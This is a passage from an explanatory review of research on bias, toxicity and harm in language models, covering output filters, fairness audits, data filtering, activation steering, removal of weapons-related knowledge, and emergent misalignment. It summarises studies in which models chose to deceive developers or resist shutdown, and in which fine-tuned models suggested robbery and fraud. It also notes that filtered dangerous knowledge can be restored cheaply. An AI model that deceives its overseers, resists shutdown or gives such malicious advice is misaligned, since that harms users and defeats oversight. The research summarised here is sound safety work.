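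Rauh and colleagues, then at DeepMind, distinguish instance harm, which comes from a single output such as a slur, from distributional harm, which comes from many outputs together and is measurable only in aggregate. Their example is "he was a doctor", which is harmless in itself but may be part of a harmful pattern if a model makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context doesn't specify one. They classified 17 tests of language models, including most of the well-known tests for stereotypes, and found that 13 measured distributional harm.

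Some of these patterns are omissions. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) imagines a program that writes fantasy stories with male villains but never female ones. Similarly, the Sparrow paper notes that its chatbot could obey the rule against stereotypes in every answer and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) showed that some requirements apply to a system as a whole rather than to its individual runs. One example is that a service should respond within a second on average. Whether a three-second delay is acceptable depends on all the other delays, so a program that examines one delay at a time cannot enforce the requirement. An equal approval rate is a requirement of the same kind.

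The loan example is invented but realistic. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications, each in two versions that differed only in the neighbourhood. The models returned a well-formed decision every time, but denial rates differed between the versions by up to 20.6 percentage points.

### Why blocking answers leaves the proportions alone

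In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) distinguish mathematically between "pointwise" conditions, which every output must meet (every text is about sports), and "distributional" conditions, which only the whole collection can meet (half of the texts mention a female character). They argue that methods that judge outputs one by one cannot enforce distributional conditions.

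Their formulas show why. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the original model writes text $x$, and let $b(x)$ be 1 if the text is permitted and 0 if it is not. If the software discards every forbidden draft and has the model try again, the probability of each text becomes

$$p(x)=\frac{a(x)\,b(x)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any two permitted texts keep the same ratio to each other as before. If a model writes "The nurse said she was tired" 88 times for every 12 times it writes the sentence with "he", and both sentences are permitted, the ratio is still 88 to 12 after filtering.

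Changing the ratio requires a weight in place of a verdict:

$$p(x)\propto a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is 1 for sentences with "she" and 0 for those with "he". Setting $\lambda$ to $\ln(12/88)$, or about −2, makes the two equally likely. A program could apply this correction to one draft at a time by discarding 76 of every 88 "she" sentences at random. But to work out the weight, someone first has to measure the proportion of "she" sentences over many drafts and choose a target for it.

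The 76 discarded sentences would be no worse than the 12 that got through, and generating them would waste a lot of computing. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this by training the model to approximate the new probabilities directly. This is still a guardrail, but it acts on the model's parameters instead of on finished text.

### Audits and programs that keep count

A large enough audit of loan decisions can detect the gap even if a filter can't. With 50 applicants per group, the same rates give 31 approvals against 27. The standard error is then almost 0.10, so the gap is about 0.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 40% of the time. An audit of this size has roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding a difference significant at the usual 5% level, and nearly one such audit in five would show group B ahead.

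*Access Denied* (2025), a study of how much data auditors need, shows that the second danger is real. Estimates of disparity became much less reliable below 1,000 cases, and when the true disparity was small, they could point to the wrong group. An auditor would need about 600 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the loan example.

The required number also depends on how often the system declines applicants. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated that if a system declines 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them declined, before a test can show that the system disadvantages the group. They also criticise the common practice of flagging a gap only when it exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.2, regardless of sample size. With that threshold, the bank's gap of 0.08 would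 not be flagged even with a million applicants.

An auditor can learn more from each case by submitting the same application twice and changing only the detail that indicates the group, as Agarwal and colleagues did. If the decision changes and the system's output isn't random, that detail caused the change. This test can expose bias in a single case, but it requires two answers, and an ordinary output filter receives only one.

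Even a large sample of answers can mislead an auditor if they all come from one kind of prompt. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one small model with four kinds of prompt. When the model continued stories, stereotyped keywords appeared in more than 5% of outputs for all four demographic groups compared. When it wrote personnel memos, the rate stayed below 5% for every group. An auditor who used only one kind of prompt could have declared the model biased or unbiased, depending on which kind they chose.

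Vladimirova and colleagues add that many audits discard blocked answers as missing data. This hides a bias that the filter itself can introduce by blocking requests about one group more often than similar requests about another. Each refusal may look reasonable, so the bias shows up only when refusal rates are compared between groups.

A program that corrects decisions as they are made needs a record of earlier ones. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes such a program, called a shield, for accept-or-reject decisions. For each person, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for overruling it. It also keeps running totals for both groups. It overrules the model in a way that keeps the total penalty as low as possible while guaranteeing that the gap between the groups is within a set limit after a fixed number of decisions.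 *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a later version that intervenes at random, with a probability that rises as the record moves further from the target.

At the bank, such a shield might turn some of group B's refusals into approvals once a gap had opened. This would work, but an applicant's result would depend partly on who had applied before. It would also take time. Cano and colleagues give the example of a target approval rate between 60% and 70%. After four decisions the rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so no shield could meet the target by then.

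Shields also require data on each person's group and a decision that can be counted. A bank could supply both, but a chatbot that writes fantasy stories produces neither. Before a program could correct a bias in the chatbot's villains, someone would have to decide that the villains' sex was worth counting and choose the right proportion.

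## Experiments that remove or rebalance text before training

Before training a model, developers can also remove, rewrite or rebalance passages in the training text, or add new ones. To test any of these changes, researchers have to train one model on the original text and another on the altered text, then compare them. Pretraining is expensive, so they run these experiments on models far smaller than commercial chatbots.

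### Filter the text, or teach the model about it?

Jeff Wu's blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021) made an early case against relying on data filters. Wu imagined a developer who wants an anti-racist model and removes every racist document from its training text. If a user asks that model for an essay defending a racist thesis, it may still write one, because it was trained on plenty of other essays and the user has supplied the thesis. Wu preferred to leave the racist text in, so that the model learns what racism is, and then fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples) to argue against such a thesis. In what he called a very imperfect analogy, he said that parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism rather than hide it.

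Wu also predicted that filters will work less well as models improve, because a better model can extrapolate further from whatever text the filter left in. He expected fine-tuning to work better, because a better model needs fewer examples to pick up the values behind them. He had no experiment to support this, and he mentioned that fine-tuning was part of his job.

Two years later, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) supplied some of the missing evidence in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from two public collections of text. To find toxic documents, they used the Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, obscenity and hostility to groups. It mislabels some neutral text, which raises the separate question of whose writing filters discard. They removed documents that scored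 above a threshold, which they varied from a lenient 0.95 to a strict 0.3. They then gave the models openings designed to provoke offensive text and counted how often the continuations scored as toxic.

Models trained on filtered text produced less toxic output, but they were also worse at recognising toxic language and at answering questions in most subject areas (results summarised in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned every model on examples of each task before testing it, so some fine-tuning on recognising toxic language did not make up for having less toxic text in the training data. A company building a moderation tool would do better to start from the unfiltered model.

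The same study tested a quality filter, which keeps text that resembles books, Wikipedia and selected websites. Models trained on the filtered text performed better, despite having less to learn from, but produced substantially more toxic output. This may be because documents with high toxicity scores had better text quality than documents with low ones, and books were the most toxic source.

The experiment used the Perspective API both to select documents for deletion and to score the model's output, so any hostility the API can't detect would have stayed in the training text and been missed in the results. Because the team scored the output for toxicity, we can conclude little about stereotypes expressed in polite language.

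### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They reasoned that few developers now release an unmodified base model, so what matters is how a model behaves with guardrails in place. Some guardrails find the model's internal representation of toxicity and steer the model away from it. A model trained on more abusive text might have a clearer representation of toxicity, which would make toxicity easier to suppress without affecting anything else.

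They defined a measure for this. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to represent them in, so the concepts have to share space. Let $v_i$ be the direction that stands for concept $i$, as a vector of length 1. The entanglement of the concept is its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

If the entanglement is 0, the direction is at right angles to those of all other concepts, and a developer can weaken the concept without affecting them. At 0.8, moving the model's activity one unit along this direction also moves it 0.8 units along the direction of some other concept. At 1, a developer can't change the two concepts separately.

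The team measured entanglement in a toy network with four dimensions and 12 patterns to represent. Three artificial sources generated the patterns, four each. Geometry sets a limit on how well 12 directions can spread out in four dimensions, since the largest entanglement among them can't fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times4}}\approx0.43$$

Patterns that were common in the training data had an average entanglement of about 0.8. When one source supplied much less data than the others, its patterns were more entangled than that. As the team restored the missing data, the entanglement of these patterns fell towards the level of the other patterns.

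The team then trained copies of a real language model, the one-billion-parameter Olmo-1B, on a mix of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive talk. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs for each mixture. The amount of C4 stayed the same in every run, so the 4chan posts didn't displace any clean text, but the total amount of training text rose with the 4chan share, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

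The base models generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose. They also became steadily better at recognising toxic language, and a moderate share improved their general knowledge. The team trained probes to detect toxicity from each of a model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with the most 4chan text than in the clean one, but more heads gave very accurate results. The team didn't measure entanglement in these models.

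Those heads matter for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening an internal representation while the model runs. Li and colleagues picked the 30 heads whose activity best indicated toxicity and shifted that activity away from it, at three strengths. They also tried instructing the models to be respectful. This table compares models trained on the best mixture, which contained 10% 4chan text, with models trained on clean text. It covers two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, the second of which concerns 13 demographic groups. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where higher means less capable.

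| Training text | Guardrail | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
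| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Weak steering gave the most impressive result. It cut the 4chan model's toxicity on ToxiGen from 49.5 to 16.3 while barely raising its loss, whereas the clean model's toxicity fell only from 41.4 to 36.3 under the same treatment. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores, but few developers would accept the accompanying rise in loss from 2.60 to 3.23, which means the model assigns the correct next token roughly half the probability it otherwise would.

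In a fair comparison, between models with similar loss, the 4chan text helps on ToxiGen but not on RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan model under medium steering has a loss of 2.85, and the clean model under strong steering has a loss of 2.88. They score 8.2 and 19.8 respectively on ToxiGen, and 14.3 and 13.3 on RealToxicityPrompts.

The effect of the 4chan text also depended on the guardrail. After direct preference optimisation, a form of alignment training on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity on ToxiGen was 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan text and 38.9 for the clean one. After fine-tuning on example answers, the two models hardly differed (37.6 and 39.3). For comparison, the team also tried labelling the training text by toxicity and then asking the model for non-toxic text. Two versions of this method reduced toxicity to 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only to 28.3 and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

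None of this removes toxicity from a model. The 4chan models were ruder before any guardrail was in place, and probes could read toxicity from them more easily, so they fail the tests of removal more clearly than the clean model does. The experiment supports the idea that suppression can work better on a pattern the model has learned well. Anyone who runs the model without the steering gets the toxic version. Li and colleagues claim a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text, which is too strong a conclusion from one-billion-parameter models and a single forum. They also say other developers would need to find their own best proportion of toxic text by experiment.

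### Dropping, rewriting and rebalancing the same text

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) measured stereotypes instead of toxicity and tried several methods on one collection of 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old may have heard. The collection consists largely of speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, but classifiers still flagged 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful.

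The models were small relatives of BERT, an older type of language model that fills gaps in sentences. Training one took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. The team measured bias indirectly, using two standard collections of sentences in stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions. They counted how often a model assigned the stereotyped version a higher probability, which an unbiased model would do half the time.

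Dropping the toxic sentences reduced bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at language. To check that the smaller amount of text wasn't responsible, Trhlik and colleagues also trained a model after dropping an equal number of harmless sentences. That model became just as much worse at language, but its bias fell less. Without this control, the fall in bias might only have meant that the team had made a worse model, because bias tends to rise with ability. Language and bias scores had a correlation of 0.83 across nine models of this small type and 0.75 across 16 standard models.

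Rewriting was less effective. The team had a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rephrase the toxic sentences without changing their meaning, and discarded the 0.42% of sentences that it couldn't clean up. Language scores rose a little, but bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the larger model brought its own style and biases into the text. Another, simpler explanation may be that preserving a sentence's meaning also preserves its stereotype, as in a polite paraphrase of an insult about women's driving.

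To rebalance the text, the team added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the text 59% longer. The model learned more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and its bias stayed clearly lower. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates slowed learning just as much but barely reduced bias, so the balancing caused the drop in bias. Another version, which used a language model to swap references to gender and race at random, reduced bias further and slightly improved the language scores.

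In the earlier calculation with 100 nurse sentences, this kind of swapping would turn 88 uses of "she" and 12 of "he" into 100 of each. It also addresses much of the problem of indirect links, because "gentle" would now appear near "he" as often as near "she". The method requires only a list of gendered words, not a list of all the associations that matter. It suits gender well because most of these words come in pairs, but it is harder to identify the counterpart of a sentence about a mosque or a wheelchair.

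Deleting hostile sentences reduced measured bias here, even though by the same calculation it should hardly change what a model learns about nurses. This is probably because the tests also cover groups that the text rarely mentions. Words for men made up 2.07% of this text, and words for Muslims made up 0.007%. When the training text contains very little about a group, a few hateful sentences can be a large part of it, so deleting them can change what the model learns about that group.

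Bias scores fell in these experiments but did not reach the unbiased level. The models can't hold a conversation or make decisions about people. Trhlik and colleagues present the experiments as a way to find promising methods with little compute, which others should confirm on larger models.

A developer can also curate the smaller body of text used for fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues, who had 77 models complete openings such as "We are", also fine-tuned models on Twitter posts by American partisans. The models' text then favoured the partisans' own side more and disparaged the other side more. The effect was much weaker when the team first deleted sentences that praised one side or disparaged the other. Relatively small deletions can limit how much fine-tuning worsens a bias, but this leaves open whether they reduce the "us versus them" bias that a model already has from pretraining.

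### Adding examples of good behaviour

Deleting text alone doesn't show a model what to do instead. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested adding examples. It studied misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what an AI system's developers intend, such as deceiving them or resisting being switched off. Misalignment isn't bias against a group, but a model could also pick it up from its training text. The web has many stories about AI systems that lie and rebel, and a model might draw on them when predicting what an "AI assistant" does next.

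The team trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first got ordinary web text. The second got web text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, which was 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The other two got ordinary text with about 1% machine-written documents added. For one model, these documents were about AI systems that misbehave, and for the other, they were about AI systems that face the same temptations and behave well. The team then gave every model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, and recorded how often it chose the misaligned action.

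| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would score 50%, because there were two options and the team presented them in both orders. The 45% for ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that training on web text makes models misbehave, since that model may have been mostly guessing. The fall to 9% is much too large to explain that way. The added documents came close to teaching the test, with about 2,800 for each scenario in the first column. But none covered the scenarios in the second column, and the score there fell to 6%.

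Adding 1% of text did more than removing 9%, and doing both gave about the same result as adding alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training text included almost no examples of AI systems in high-stakes situations, so the model learned little about the reasons for and against harmful actions. The added documents often showed an AI system considering the misaligned action and then deciding against it. Similar documents could address stereotypes by showing characters who notice they are about to mistake a surgeon for a nurse and stop themselves, but this experiment didn't include any.

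The effect weakened but persisted after all four models got the same alignment training. When the team then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples 9%. That gap of 25 percentage points was down from 36 before alignment training. The model trained with extra stories of misbehaving AI was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. This fits Li and colleagues' finding with 4chan that guardrails may work better on a pattern already present in the model's training data.

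Models that received the examples only in the last 1% of base-model training still got most of the benefit. However, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model trained on the added documents throughout dropped from 66% to 55%. The team couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The models were also tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from behaving well when given real work.

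### Removing a body of knowledge

Data filtering has worked most clearly on factual knowledge. Developers want to keep some knowledge from the public, especially how to make weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge shrank by a third, and it kept its useful abilities.

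In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more aggressively and tested the resulting models more thoroughly. They targeted biology that might help someone build a weapon, and measured the models' knowledge of it with a public set of harmless stand-in questions. The simplest version of their filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the rest did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team found no loss on tests of other subjects.

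They then tried to bring the knowledge back. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly restored it in models that had learned the material and then received a guardrail, which suggests the guardrail had only suppressed it. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models. Fine-tuning on the relevant scientific papers does eventually teach them the material, but they resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best guardrails. By the tests used here, filtering removed the knowledge or came very close to removing it.

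The filtering left one large gap, since the models easily used a passage containing the answer when it came with the question. Wu had raised the same problem with the racist essay, where the user supplies what the filter removed.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how finely to filter training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A document filter has to keep or discard a whole travel guide, even if only one paragraph is about malaria tablets. Their token filter marked only the medical words. They then either left those words in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

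They measured the effect of filtering by how much less compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, an unfiltered model needs about 1/30 of the compute of a model trained with the document filter, and less than 1/7,000 of the compute of one trained with the token filter that used placeholders. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

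Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. Models trained with the token filter learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. Rathi and Radford call this surprising because studies of toxicity had found that filtering made models harder to align.

Further training can quickly close such a gap in knowledge, at least in protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study partly from the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as a language model learns from words. Removing all virus proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting virus proteins and barely changed their predictions for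 other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the ability within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the amount used in pretraining. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in computing.

Larger models did need more computation to recover. A model of 650 million parameters needed less than a third as much as the largest, and the smallest recovered almost at once. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that anyone with suitable text could undo the filter of O'Brien and colleagues for less than $100. The text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the papers and test questions in their field had cost over $200,000 to assemble, whereas most protein data is public. The AI Security Institute's own summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls the method effective and selective "but not necessarily durable".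 It adds that developers have sometimes cited such filters as a reason they could safely publish a model.

The filtered model never had the removed knowledge, so the $80 paid for teaching it something new rather than recovering something hidden. This was cheap because the model already had extensive general knowledge of proteins. The distinction hardly matters to someone worried about weapons, but it matters for bias because a company that fine-tunes a clean model on its own old emails could teach it the company's prejudices from scratch.

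### Why facts come out more easily than tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues found their success hard to reconcile with the experiments on toxicity, and ran further tests on models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. Those models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt with a series of bad examples could still lead them to misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filters work on knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, but not on tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. They present this as speculation, but several results are consistent with it.

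In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data. A model of 650 million parameters got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. Nothing in the remaining data could fill the gap. A stereotype about nurses is not confined to a distinct set of texts. Thousands of ordinary sentences support it, and a model can rebuild it from whichever ones a filter leaves in. A model can produce an insult from even less, by combining the angry language it has learned with the word for a group.

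Facts are also easier to find than biases. Documents about engineering viruses use words that few other documents use, so a list of terms catches most of them. A sentence like "The nurse said she would be back in a minute" can help teach a model to associate nurses with women, but it has no distinctive words for a filter to match.

Removing text also affects knowledge and tendencies differently. A model that has read nothing about a virus gets questions about it wrong, which is what the developer wanted. But when a model writes about a nurse, it still has to choose a pronoun, even if it has read nothing about the sex of nurses, and it will choose based on whatever else it knows. To change a tendency, the developer has to provide an alternative. That may be why swapping genders and adding good examples worked well in these experiments, and why Tice and colleagues found that deletion alone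 helped less.

The line between facts and prejudices is not sharp. Facts are scattered across documents too, which is why Rathi and Radford's token filter worked better than their document filter. And some prejudices resemble facts in how they appear in text. A conspiracy theory about a small religious group makes specific claims in a recognisable vocabulary, and most of its text is probably in relatively few documents. A filter might remove it almost as cleanly as virology, but leave the nurse stereotype in place.

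Wu's prediction that filters would work less well as models improve has so far been wrong for filters that remove knowledge. Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues, both found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, because unfiltered models gain more from the text in question as they grow. But Wu's prediction was about racism, and that question remains open. Longpre and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 1.5 billion parameters, Li and colleagues ran theirs on models with one billion, and Trhlik and colleagues used even smaller models. Even the models with 6.9 billion parameters are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones, as Tice and colleagues say of their own.

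The work on bias also lacks the test that made the biology results convincing. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on unrelated text and found that the missing knowledge did not return. Trhlik and colleagues showed that a model trained on balanced text has weaker stereotypes. But they didn't then train it on a little unbalanced text and compare how fast the stereotypes came back with how fast a new model learns them.

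## Experiments that train models on junk, flawed or covertly biased text

"Junk in, junk out" is a variant of "garbage in, garbage out", a saying from the early decades of computing. It warned programmers that even a program without errors gives wrong answers if it is given wrong figures. The risk is greater with a language model because the training text shapes the program itself, so bad text could affect every answer the model gives rather than a single set of results.

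People who apply the saying "garbage in, garbage out" to language models usually mean both that bad text makes a bad model and that clean text makes a clean one. Both claims can be tested. Data filtering depends on the second, which doesn't follow from the first, just as "smoking makes people ill" doesn't imply that all non-smokers are healthy.

### A diet of tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether training on junk text makes a language model worse. "Brain rot" is slang for the mental decline supposedly caused by too much trivial online content. The team took a million public posts written on Twitter (now X) between 2021 and 2023 and used two methods to separate junk from better material.

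One method sorted posts by length and popularity. Junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while the comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no reactions. The other method used GPT-4o-mini to label posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about a perfect life, and as high quality if they contained facts or careful reasoning. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators 76% of the time.

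The team then continued the pretraining of four small models that had already had alignment training. Each model read 1.22 million tokens of posts, with a junk share between 0 and 100%. Afterwards it got a round of instruction tuning, a form of alignment training that uses example requests and answers, so that it could follow the test instructions again. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four:

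| Share of junk | Science questions | Long documents | Harmful requests | Psychopathy | Science questions (junk chosen by content) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 | 77.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 67.7 |

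All scores run from 0 to 100. The science column gives the percentage of hard school questions that the model got right when asked to reason step by step, and the next column measures how well it found information in long texts. The harmful requests column rates how far the model went along with such requests, and the psychopathy score comes from a multiple-choice personality test. Higher scores are worse in both. In every column but the last, the team chose the junk by popularity and length.

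As the share of short, popular posts rose, the model got steadily worse at science questions. Posts that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as junk did much less damage. The science score fell only when all the posts were junk, and a 20% share of good posts prevented this. This is a problem for data filters, because quality filters usually judge what a text says. When Xing and colleagues separated popularity from length, popularity made a difference of 16.6 points on the science questions and length a difference of 10. The popular posts were angrier and more negative on average, but they offer that only as a possible explanation.

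The immediate cause of over 70% of the wrong answers was that the model gave no reasoning before it answered. After training on short, popular posts, the figure was 84%. Training on a million tokens of very short texts may simply have taught the model to be brief. After six rounds in which GPT-4o-mini pointed out gaps and the model revised its answer, the model skipped reasoning about as often as it did originally, although GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, may have supplied some of the missing reasoning. When the model criticised its own answers, it made more mistakes than before.

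The personality results are much weaker than the reasoning results. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the popular junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on long posts that nobody had reacted to, so about half of the increase came from training on tweets of any kind. The other models showed no comparable rise. After the popular junk, Qwen2.5 7B went from 0.5 to 1.1, and Qwen3 4B fell from 21.5 to 2.1. Reasoning got worse in all four models. On the science questions, Llama scored 14.9 points lower after the junk than after the long, unpopular posts, and the other models scored between 3.9 and 6.7 points lower. None of the tests measured bias against a group.

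Further training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which came to nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. Afterwards, the gap between Llama's score and its original score had shrunk from 20 points to 17 on the science questions and from 23 to 9 on long documents. Further pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text helped less. Making smaller adjustments to the parameters at each step of training on the junk largely prevented the damage.

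The team calls this a pilot study, and its design limits what it can show about pretraining. Xing and colleagues point out that tweets are common in pretraining text, so the original Llama had probably been trained on many of them, mixed with vastly more text of other kinds, and it still scored 77.2. The experiment trained a finished model on tweets, then gave it a short round of instruction tuning. Tweets have far more influence at that stage than as a small part of a large mixture. Training on them then also disturbs the earlier alignment training, which even harmless further training can weaken. The results are good evidence that concentrated junk late in training does harm, but they reveal little about the same junk spread through pretraining, where even Li and colleagues' 4chan posts made toxicity easier to correct.

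### Bad code and bad advice

Training on a much narrower kind of bad text can change a model's behaviour beyond the subject of that text. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer with a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

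Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also wrote sets of 6,000 questions and answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong versions of each set. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and gave it 44 unrelated prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

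Training on the correct versions caused no misalignment, but training on any of the wrong ones did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder to filter out because they are harder to spot. Datasets that were only partly flawed also caused misalignment, which appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong or when 75% of the code was insecure.

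Many other teams have since found the effect. Wang and colleagues cite one that got a model with 14 billion parameters to give misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists replications across model families and sizes, but warns that rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the model, the data and the training set-up. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models trained on sets of between 1,089 and 1,247 examples of harmful advice about medicine, finance or sport also gave harmful answers on distant subjects, including gender roles.

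To find out why fine-tuning on insecure code would make a model suggest robbing a bank, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks the activity into about two million features. They looked for features that had become more active and that changed the model's behaviour when strengthened or weakened. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

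Their explanation starts in pretraining, where a model learns to predict the words of many sorts of people, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice then reinforces whatever makes such advice more probable. The model can learn each bad answer separately, or it can strengthen a character who would give bad advice on anything, including banks. Filtering every villain out of the pretraining text would not be a sensible way to prevent this, because it would mean discarding most novels and a good deal of history.

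The change was easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using 120 correct answers about health instead reduced them to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. Neither set of examples seems to have removed the misaligned character. A few thousand examples brought it out and 120 more suppressed it, so it was probably in the model all along, and training only changed how readily it appeared. That would also explain why Llama's reasoning was so much harder to repair, since the model had to relearn a lost skill rather than just switch to a different character.

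Most of this evidence comes from text that a language model wrote to be consistently wrong. A company's old emails also contain many mistakes, but they are not all wrong in the same way. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written text, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

### Numbers that carry a preference

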